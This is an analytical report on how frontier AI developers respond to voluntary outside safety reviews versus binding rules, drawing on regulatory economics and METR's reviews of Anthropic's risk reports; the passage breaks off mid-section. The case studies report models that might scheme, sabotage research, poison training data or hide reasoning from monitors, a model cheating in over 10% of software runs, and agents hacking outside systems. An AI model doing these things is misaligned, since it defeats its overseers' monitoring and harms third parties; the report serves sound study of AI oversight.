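# Voluntary safety reviews and binding regulation of frontier AI developers: what non-binding recommendations achieve

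## What voluntary reviews and binding rules are

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test their own models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and several now let outsiders examine part of that work. An outside evaluator reports findings, which are statements that something is wrong, risky or poorly supported, and may recommend what the developer should do about them. Most of these reviews are voluntary, meaning that the developer agreed to the assessment, could have refused or ended it, and may ignore the advice. A binding rule is a legal duty, and an authority or a court can punish a developer that breaches it.

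In August 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a report saying that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description. METR had no power to make Anthropic change the wording. This report is about how developers respond to such suggestions, and whether they respond differently when the law requires them to comply.

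### What the reviewer examines

Most reviews are tests of a model. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of areas including deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the British government's testers work. They start with automated questions and tasks, which take one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If a score is worrying or surprising, they follow up with slower manual tests. In the most serious cases, specialists probe the model for several weeks, sometimes with trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. These tests give the developer specific findings, such as an attack that gets past its safeguards, but the findings may come late because testers often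 work under time pressure shortly before a launch.

Other reviewers don't need access to the model. They read a risk report, the developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose, and assess whether the evidence supports the conclusion. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, calls this kind of work a holistic review in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The reviewer checks each step from test results to safety claim for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

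A reviewer can also check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, which is its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. These compliance reviews are less established. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted outside assessments by type in a table on the forum LessWrong, and the only compliance review listed is a proposal from the research centre GovAI.

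In early 2026 METR carried out a wider review, of risk at the level of the company. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR wanted to know how much danger came from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that the companies were using in-house and that might pursue goals nobody had given them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that reviews should look beyond the model, because risk comes from the way software, hardware and governance interact, and because a model can do harm without leaving the company. They found that, as of December 2025, reviewers seldom assessed governance or safety culture.

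After an accident, reviewers examine the incident itself. In 2026 METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated when they hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the failure has already happened, the developer can hardly argue that the risk is hypothetical.

Buck distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence across all of these. Testers generate facts, while readers of risk reports analyse evidence that came mostly from the company. Buck suspects that the two call for different skills, doubts that one organisation should do both, and finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* combine them. The distinction also matters for what advice achieves, because a developer told about a broken safeguard has to repair it or leave it broken, whereas one told about a weak argument can simply rewrite the argument.

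### Who the main reviewers are

METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In October 2026, a METR team also began receiving what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Its members are therefore embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access inside the company. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists, for example, a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before and after release for the British government. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, a name it used until February 2025, it wrote that the science was too young for such tests to certify a system as safe.

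The American counterpart is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page under the body's new name, says it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, such as hacking or help with chemical weapons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing is too strong, because NIST lists recent material from the centre, including draft guidance open for comment until February 2027.

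CAISSI can test some models without the developer's permission. It assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Most leading American models are closed, so even a government tester needs the developer's agreement to get early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. That is overstated, since the two government bodies are not vendors, but they also depend on the developer's consent for early access.

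### Degrees of bindingness

Several arrangements lie between advice and a legal order. The weakest is a private suggestion. The AI Security Institute can tell a developer which attacks defeated its safeguards so that the developer can strengthen them, but nobody else has to be told whether it did. A published recommendation, such as METR's remark about "roughly two", is no more binding, but it lets customers, journalists and legislators check whether the developer followed it.

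A recommendation can be non-binding and still require a public reply, as in American transport law. When the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary has 90 days to answer in writing. The secretary may refuse but must give reasons, and the public can read both the recommendation and the reply.

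Developers can also bind themselves by contract. In November 2026 Apollo Research announced a pilot in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work essential. The agreement covers what Apollo may say, so OpenAI could fully honor it while rejecting every recommendation Apollo makes. A company that only signs a public pledge, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, takes on less of an obligation, because the Accord is a voluntary pact.

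A law can require a review without requiring anyone to follow its recommendations. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. It does not require any particular response to the result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. Similarly, a statute that requires audits of frontier developers may leave every recommendation in the audit as optional as METR's suggestion to Anthropic.

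Drug regulation is an example of the strictest degree, a legal duty to act on the result. An American manufacturer may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Brundage and colleagues trace this requirement to a sulfanilamide medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937, and the later requirement that drugs also be effective to the thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961.

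A review can therefore be voluntary in some respects and binding in others, depending on whether the developer must submit to it, whether the developer must answer the reviewer, and whether the developer must change anything.

### What can change, and what caused the change

A developer can respond by changing its documents, its practices, or its decisions about training and release. Document changes include a reworded claim in a risk report or a new test in a safety framework. They are the easiest to observe, since anyone can compare two versions, and they often take the least effort. Practices are what the company does from day to day, including how it monitors its agents, how it guards model weights, and which attacks its safeguards can withstand. Decisions about training and release include delaying a launch, limiting who may use a model, or stopping a training run, and these can cost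 a developer the most.

A change in one of the three is poor evidence of a change in the others. If Anthropic had written "roughly two", its readers would have known more, but its research would have gone on at the same speed. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety issues, which developers then addressed before release. That is a useful change in practice, but it doesn't show whether any developer would have postponed its launch if the fixes had taken longer.

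A change counts as uptake if it matches a recommendation or addresses a finding. Attribution also requires evidence that the review caused the change. Outsiders can often see uptake but can seldom establish its cause, so they may credit a review with changes it did not cause or overlook changes it did.

Some effects of reviews do not appear in the public record. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeated rounds of feedback between reviewer and developer, and a flaw that the developer fixes in the second round will never appear in the published text. METR sent each participant in its 2026 exercise a private report before the public one, which gave the companies a chance to make changes privately. Brundage and colleagues note that developers often update their systems without giving outsiders access for a fresh assessment, so a reviewer may not know that a flaw has been fixed. They also suggest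 that a developer expecting a review may invest in stronger safeguards beforehand. A count of recommendations followed would leave out those safeguards, because they were added before any recommendation was written.

The opposite error is to credit a review with a change the developer would have made anyway. Developers run their own tests alongside the outside ones, and both may reveal the same fault. An incident can also lead the developer and the reviewer to the same remedy at about the same time. Dates are of limited help in identifying the cause, as a case from government shows. On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the administration had finalised voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. But *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen,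 2026) also reports that President Trump had given his team its instructions in June, so the incidents may have sped up the work but did not start it.

Regulatory threat, the prospect that a legislature or agency will impose duties if voluntary action falls short, is even harder to separate out. In May 2026 the US centre announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to government evaluation of their models before public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) dates the announcement to one day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. Companies do not usually negotiate such agreements overnight, so the press reports themselves are very unlikely to have prompted these. But a company in talks with the government may well have known what officials were considering, and the prospect of a binding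 rule may have contributed a good deal to a formally voluntary agreement.

Several causes can also act together. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access, in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. The White House Accord came later that month. On 16 November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that OpenAI presented the programme as keeping its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Anthropic's pledge, Altman's promise and White House pressure may all have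 contributed to the programme, but OpenAI attributed it to the Accord, which was the least demanding of the three.

Better evidence that a recommendation caused a change is possible in principle. A developer may say that it made the change because of the recommendation, though it has some interest in appearing responsive. The change may include a detail that only the reviewer had proposed. The most persuasive evidence would be a comparison with a similar developer that faced the same incidents and political pressure but was not reviewed. However, there are few frontier developers, and METR's 2026 exercise alone included four of them.

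## Why a developer might follow advice it can ignore

There are five main reasons a developer might follow a recommendation that nobody can enforce. It may learn something useful, or its own staff may already want the change. It may also fear a lawsuit or damage to its reputation, or hope to avoid legislation.

### Information, staff, reputation and lawsuits

The simplest reason to follow a recommendation is that it contains information the developer did not have. If an outside tester finds a way to make a model give instructions for producing a nerve agent, the developer has good reason to fix the flaw without being threatened, because it could harm the company as well as the public. Advice is less likely to persuade a developer that already has the facts but disagrees about what they imply, as can happen when a reviewer criticises the reasoning in a risk report. METR, for instance, based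 its suggestion of "roughly two" on figures that Anthropic had supplied.

A review can also help employees who already wanted the change it recommends. In *Responsive Regulation*, a book about how governments get firms to comply with rules, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue against treating a firm as a single actor. A firm is made up of departments and individuals, and they think even one executive can have a profit-seeking side and a law-abiding side. Suppose a developer's safety team wants another month of testing while its product team wants to launch. An outside report recommending the extra month may contain nothing new to either team, but it makes the safety team's position harder to dismiss as excessive caution. Whether this changes the decision depends on someone senior being undecided. If the company does delay the launch, it is hard to know how much the review contributed, because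 the company could truthfully say that it had been considering the delay all along.

Reputation matters to executives even when little money is at stake. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on interviews with executives at large corporations that had faced publicity crises over alleged wrongdoing. Few of the companies had suffered serious financial damage, yet the executives cared deeply about the bad publicity and regarded their own and their company's reputation as priceless. Executives have an obvious reason to say this. Braithwaite's observations of nursing-home inspections are better evidence because they concern what managers agreed to do. Where the authorities never prosecuted, for-profit homes often still agreed to costly improvements, and some managers said they thought the inspector was right about what the residents needed. But nursing-home managers see their residents every day, whereas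 the people a frontier model might harm are mostly strangers to its developer. A developer that delays a launch may also risk far more money than a nursing home that makes improvements.

Ignoring a written warning, even a non-binding one, can make a later accident more expensive for a developer. Under American negligence law, a company may owe damages if it failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. If a reviewer warned the company months earlier about the fault that caused the accident, the company will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The same risk can deter a developer from commissioning a review, or lead its lawyers to ask the reviewer to deliver the most sensitive advice orally.

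### A simple decision rule

Most of these considerations fit into one inequality. A developer adopts a recommendation if

b + qR + pF ≥ C

Here b is the developer's own benefit from the change, q is the chance that others notice a refusal, and R is the reputational loss if they do. p is the chance that refusal leads to a legal penalty, and F is the size of that penalty, such as court damages or a fine like those the European Union can impose on AI developers. C is the cost of adopting the recommendation, including any delay to a launch.

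In an invented example, in millions of dollars, b = 5, R = 50 and C = 40. If no law applies and q is 0.2, the left side is 5 + 10 = 15, which is less than C, so the developer declines the advice. If the reviewer publishes the recommendation and q rises to 0.8, the left side becomes 5 + 40 = 45, and the developer adopts it. If the recommendation is unpublished and q stays at 0.2, a law that creates a 10% chance of a penalty of 300 adds 30, which also brings the left side to 45.

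In this example, publicity alone is enough once q reaches 0.7. If q stays at 0.2, the chance of the penalty has to be at least about 8%. A law enforced half as often as in the example (p = 0.05) brings the sum only to 30 and does not change the developer's decision. New information could be enough without a law or a higher q. If the reviewer shows that the flaw would cost the developer itself 30, then b is 30, the sum is 40, and the developer accepts the advice even with q at 0.2.

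The result depends heavily on C. Rewording a sentence in a risk report costs almost nothing, so a developer might do it for a small b alone. Postponing a major launch might cost 500. Even if everyone noticed the refusal and the 10% chance of a penalty applied, the left side would be 5 + 50 + 30 = 85, and the developer would launch on schedule. If developers behave roughly like this, voluntary reviews will change many documents but few release dates, and counting adopted recommendations would exaggerate the reviews' influence.

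The rule omits harm to outsiders. If the flaw would do an expected $1 billion of damage to other people, the developer counts only the part that comes back to it through R or F. It could therefore apply the rule correctly and still reject advice that would have been worth far more to society than it cost.

It also treats adoption as all or nothing, but a developer can look for the cheapest change that observers will accept. If a token version of the safeguard costs 10, the real one costs 40, and outsiders cannot distinguish them, the developer will prefer the token version whether it fears publicity or a penalty. Raising the penalty does not help unless inspectors can tell the two apart.

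Finally, the terms may affect one another. Ayres and Braithwaite think that most corporate actors obey the law most of the time just because it is the law, and that relying heavily on punishment can destroy the goodwill of those who already meant to behave responsibly. One nursing-home administrator complained to Braithwaite that the industry was treated "like a bad girl". If the same holds for AI developers, a larger pF may persuade the reluctant ones but make the cooperative ones more defensive.

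### Heading off regulation

A separate reason a developer might follow advice is the hope of avoiding a law, which economists have studied mostly in connection with pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a regulator that negotiates a voluntary agreement with a polluter while legislation remains possible. The polluter weighs the cost of the agreement against the expected cost of the law. If it sees a 30% chance of a law that would cost it $100 million, and cares only about expected cost, it should be willing to spend up to $30 million on an agreement that removes the threat.

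For a single firm, Segerson and Miceli find that an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and that the firm generally cuts more pollution under it when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can achieve the best outcome for society, though it may not. A signed agreement between a government and a frontier AI developer is therefore weak evidence that its terms are demanding, because even a slight threat of legislation can produce an agreement with weak terms.

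When there are several developers, each has an incentive to let the others adopt the recommendations. Suppose a law would cost each of four developers $200 million, and one developer's adoption of a recommendation would reduce the chance of the law by two percentage points. Adoption is then worth $4 million to that developer and $16 million to the four together. If adoption costs $10 million, it benefits the industry as a whole but leaves the developer that adopts worse off. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) examines an industry that faces a tax unless it meets a joint emissions target, and finds that a subgroup of firms has reason to take part even though others can free-ride. By analogy, some developers might accept reviews while others benefit from the lower risk of legislation without accepting them.

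*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) adds the public to the model. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers observe the cuts and decide whether to bear the cost of organising and lobbying for stricter rules. If they do, the firms lobby too, and the government may require further cuts. The firms then produce and sell their goods.

The firms can keep consumers from lobbying for a law by cutting pollution enough that a law would no longer be worth the effort. This makes sense only when organising is moderately difficult for consumers. If it is very hard, consumers pose no threat and the firms need not do anything. If it is very easy, the firms would have to cut so much to satisfy consumers that they may prefer to face the lobbying.

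Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on American releases of 17 toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. They used the share of a state's people who belonged to conservation groups as their measure of regulatory threat, and found that releases were lower where that share was larger. Their analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution itself drives people to join. The result fits the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of regulatory threat, because members may also put pressure on firms as customers, neighbours or employees. The voluntary cuts also followed a federal requirement, introduced in 1987, to disclose toxic releases publicly. Maxwell and colleagues cautiously suggest that this disclosure increased the threat of regulation in most states where organising had been difficult.

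Their model assumes that a firm cannot reverse its voluntary cuts later, perhaps because it has built them into its production technology. Frontier developers can usually reverse their voluntary measures, for example by rewriting a safety framework or ending an evaluator's access. A legislature that holds back from regulating because of voluntary reviews therefore has less assurance than the consumers in the model that the measures will last.

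Ayres and Braithwaite explain how a threat of sanctions can work even when it is seldom carried out. They build on a game-theoretic analysis by John Scholz, in which the regulator cooperates with a firm until the firm cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again. They extend this into a pyramid of measures, in which the regulator starts with persuasion and moves up to harsher sanctions only if the firm keeps refusing. They expect persuasion to succeed more often when the regulator has large and varied sanctions in reserve, and they warn that profit-driven firms will exploit a system that relies on persuasion alone. Segerson's *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (2018) likewise cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation.

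Most outside reviewers of frontier AI can only persuade, which is the base of the pyramid, and governments determine whether stronger measures can follow. On this account, a developer that considers legislation remote has little reason to accept expensive advice from METR, however good it is.

### When silence counts as bad news

Publicity can persuade a developer to follow a recommendation only if outsiders notice when it refuses, and the developer often controls what they see. A result in economics implies that this control should give it very little advantage. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will disclose even unfavourable information about their products.

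Suppose an outside reviewer gives every developer a safety score between 0 and 100, and the scores are evenly spread. Each developer may publish its score or hide it, but cannot falsify it. If customers assume that a silent developer has the average score of 50, every developer with more than 50 gains by publishing. Customers then realise that the silent developers all score below 50, and lower their estimate to 25. Now the developers between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. This continues until customers assume that a silent developer has the worst possible score, and hiding a score no longer helps anyone.

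In Milgrom's version, a salesman may conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom suggests that the same kind of game could describe a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator.

This result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect withholding. In *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University teaching slides, the second condition is that a firm's manager always has the information and the market knows it. The slides add that if the manager might have no information, the market can no longer interpret silence as the worst possible news.

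Voluntary reviews often fail this condition, because a customer who sees no published review cannot tell whether the review went badly or never took place. Suppose 40% of developers have a serious flaw, reviews always find it, and developers publish only the good reviews. If customers know that every developer has been reviewed, they can conclude that any developer without a published review has a flaw. If a random half of developers have been reviewed and customers do not know which half, the probability that a developer without a published review has a flaw rises only from 40% to 57%. If one developer in ten has been reviewed, the probability is 43%, and customers learn almost nothing from the lack of a published review. A developer that leaves a review partway through can benefit from the same ambiguity, and METR's pilot allowed this by including a silent exit option.

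Silence is also less damaging to a developer when it could have an innocent explanation, such as an inconclusive test. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests occasionally fail to give a clear answer. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones. Buyers cannot tell the bad results from the inconclusive ones, so they think somewhat better of a bad product than they should. A developer can also have legitimate reasons not to publish a review, since it might reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to get past a safeguard.

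People may also be too trusting even when they know the other side has information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which some participants held private information and could choose whether to disclose it to others. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many recipients were not suspicious enough when nothing was disclosed, unless they had repeated feedback. Customers of AI companies rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what an unpublished review contained.

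A fairly modest law could restore much of the pressure by requiring developers to announce each review when it begins, and to state at the end whether the reviewer has published its findings and what the company removed. Every recommendation would remain optional, but outsiders would know when a developer was withholding something. In the decision rule, this would raise q without adding a penalty for rejecting the advice.

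### Whether voluntary reviews delay regulation

If developers accept reviews partly to avoid laws, the reviews may serve that purpose well. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. This is good evidence that voluntary measures can reduce the demand for regulation, but weaker evidence that they keep laws from passing, since that also depends on lobbying, elections and accidents. Full participation may be easier to achieve among the few frontier developers than in an industry with thousands of firms.

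Delay is not always bad for the public. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) finds that the possibility of self-regulation causes delays but also saves administrative costs. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, consumers are better off when firms pre-empt a law than they would be if they had fought for one. Consumers in that model can see how much pollution the firms have cut, and can still lobby if it is too little. The public can see much less clearly how far a voluntary review has reduced the risk from an AI model, so it could mistakenly decide not to lobby.

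A different worry is that people will get used to evaluations without consequences. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that whenever a developer releases a model despite alarming test results and no disaster follows, opponents of regulation gain a precedent for ignoring the next warning. Leicht wants evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to unrestricted release, so that people can later check whether the evaluators raised a false alarm. He accepts that this would take evaluators beyond reporting what they observed, and suggests that another body could make the recommendation.

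Some campaigners against superintelligence also accuse evaluators of shifting the burden of proof. They argue that when experts warn that a technology could cause human extinction, its developers should have to prove that it is safe. Outside testing instead lets a company proceed until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. This is a fair criticism of tests for dangerous abilities, because testers may miss an ability that a model has, and the developer can then present their failure to find it as reassurance.

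The accusation is less convincing as a criticism of voluntary review in general. Without such reviews or a law, developers would not have to prove anything, so there would be no burden of proof to shift. Reviews of risk reports even put that burden roughly where the campaigners want it, on the developer, although the developer can still release the model if its argument fails.

Defenders of voluntary review reply that it makes later legislation easier. A legislature that wants to require safety tests needs someone to design them and enough trained people to run them. If METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute already do this work, legislators can make an existing practice compulsory. Some defenders point out that American drug regulation also developed in stages, though it owed much to public disasters as well as to preparatory work.

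The European Union, California and New York all adopted laws on advanced AI while voluntary reviews were spreading, so such reviews do not prevent regulation altogether. It is much harder to know whether those laws would have come sooner or been stricter without the reviews. Critics also say that evaluations take money and talent away from campaigns for legislation. This is plausible for money, but many people who are good at testing models would probably not have become lobbyists.

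Reviewers and regulators can also work together. In *Responsive regulation*, a short online summary of the theory, Braithwaite argues that regulation needs third parties because money will corrupt it if only the state and business take part. Outside evaluators could fill that role if they were sufficiently independent of the companies and governments were prepared to act on their findings.

### The case against early mandates

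Even people who eventually want binding rules may think it is too early to write them, partly because the tests are immature. Leicht imagines a legal threshold for scheming, beyond which a developer could not deploy a model or connect it to the internet. If testers got a model to scheme under artificial conditions, safety advocates would say it had crossed the threshold, and critics would reply that the testers had prompted the scheming. A law with such a threshold could block harmless models and approve dangerous ones. Voluntary reviews rely on the same immature tests, but the developer can disregard a result it thinks is wrong, which is useful if it is right about the test but dangerous if it is mistaken.

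Another objection is that companies will do little more than the text of the law requires. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) observes that New York City's audit requirement for hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. It also warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. Ayres and Braithwaite describe how punitive enforcement can make this worse, as firms exploit loopholes and the state responds with ever more specific rules. However, a developer can also make a token change to satisfy a voluntary reviewer, and nobody can punish it for doing so.

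Detailed rules may also become outdated quickly. A statute that names a particular test could keep requiring it long after it had become too easy for new models, or after developers had learned to train models to pass it. Developers would still have to pay for the test, and the public might keep trusting the result.

All three objections apply mainly to laws that prescribe a test or set a pass mark. They are much weaker against laws that require developers to admit reviewers, announce that a review is under way or answer its findings in writing, because legislators can impose those duties without agreeing on which scores are dangerous. Legislators could also let an agency choose the tests, since an agency can usually revise a technical standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Developers would then have good reason to lobby the agency, however.

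## What changed after published reviews of company risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public evidence of how a frontier developer responds when outsiders criticise its reasoning, because METR saw drafts and recorded how some of them changed after it commented. It published three reviews between October 2025 and May 2026. They involve one reviewer and one developer that volunteered, so other companies may well respond less readily. METR finished each review after the models were already in public use, so they can't be used to test whether advice delays a launch.

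METR graded its objections in much the same way in all three reviews. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the developer's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a supporting claim but does not overturn the main conclusion, and a critical issue is serious enough to threaten that conclusion. METR rated none of its objections critical.

### The pilot sabotage report, October 2025

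Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties the company might later have under its own safety framework. They asked whether the Claude models then in use might take harmful actions on their own initiative and so contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. They considered nine ways this could happen, including poisoning the training data of future models and distorting decisions inside a major government. Their case relied on the claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

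In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the report's conclusion but not with all of its reasoning. METR's evaluators began work on 20 August 2025 and commented on the final version of the report, dated 26 October. The published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier draft.

At least 11 of METR's 23 original objections were gone from the published review, which listed 12 issues. The true number is probably higher, because METR notes that some of the 12 were new. If four were new, for instance, then 15 of the original 23 had gone. The totals also leave out points that METR raised in conversation or in messages, some of which Anthropic addressed. They do not show how many objections Anthropic answered by editing its report.

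The change easiest to attribute to the review is that Anthropic revised parts of its report after a follow-up question from METR. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for mentioning scheming, deception or similar misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. A model penalised in this way may learn to leave such thoughts out of its reasoning while still acting on them, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring the reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible.

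There is good evidence that METR's request led to the correction. METR states that Anthropic investigated because of the request, and Anthropic checked METR's text before publication without changing it. The correction also weakened Anthropic's case, so the company had little reason to volunteer it. METR could hardly have made the discovery alone, since it depended on Anthropic for information about how the company had trained its models.

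METR also attributed another edit to its request that Anthropic summarise redacted material on how the company ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic wrote in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and added some details about how Opus 4.1 differed. It did not publish the estimate itself. METR thought this was appropriate, although it had not been able to verify the figure directly.

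Anthropic left three significant issues unresolved. It had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, and METR thought current systems might be able to do either if the company took no precautions. METR also thought a model could pursue a hidden aim without writing about it, because training might make pursuing it almost instinctive. And METR thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, had not distorted the tests of the model's behaviour. Anthropic could have dealt with the first objection by explaining itself better, but the other two required new experiments or a less confident claim.

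### The Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026

METR published two versions of its next review, which covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone can see which objections METR dropped. In that report, Anthropic again concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the evaluators received a draft on 11 February 2026, sent Anthropic their comments on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. They then removed two significant issues, six minor ones and another that METR and Anthropic had already resolved in private correspondence.

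Most of these objections were requests for a fuller or clearer argument. For example, Anthropic had based a central argument on the idea that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. METR pointed out that such goals might also come from earlier training on text. It also wanted Anthropic to state which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a testable form. A minor objection was that Anthropic had given no reason for its claim that poisoned data would struggle to compete with ordinary training data. A capable author could meet most of these objections by adding a few paragraphs.

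METR could also withdraw an objection without any change to the public report. Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and METR wanted to know why before treating this as good news. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but the explanation does not appear in the risk report. Anthropic may have had a good reason to keep it private. Still, a reader who compares two lists of issues will wrongly count the withdrawn objection as an improvement to the report.

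Anthropic's private answers to METR did not always strengthen its case. It had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

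Six significant issues remained in the later version. Several concerned evaluation awareness, which METR had already criticised in October. METR expected that the model could recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, in which case good behaviour in them would reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed or that cast doubt on them. On one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. The misbehaviour did not amount to a coherent plan, but it led METR to think that worse behaviour might have gone unnoticed.

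Another of the six is more surprising because it would have been so easy to fix. In 2025, Anthropic listed the assumptions its conclusion depended on, including that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards. The 2026 report left this assumption out, and the revised draft still omitted it after METR asked Anthropic to include it. Perhaps the company was no longer sure that the assumption held, and admitting this would have been harder than adding a sentence.

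METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in both versions, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. When METR published the reviews on 12 March, it still expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the revised draft, so it advised readers to start with its review of the original. The nine deletions reflect a draft Anthropic wrote for METR, which is slightly less than a change to the published report.

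### The survey of 16 staff, May 2026

The third review shows most clearly how a developer can be expected to correct a detail while the main criticism stands. It covers the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The danger is that AI systems might take over scientific work, especially AI research, and speed up progress too much for anyone to keep it safe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Most of its tests had become too easy for its models to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

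The key question put to the 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the lowest answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees would choose this answer whether they put the chance at 40% or 1%, so Anthropic could not tell those estimates apart. The difference matters because Anthropic wanted to call the risk very low.

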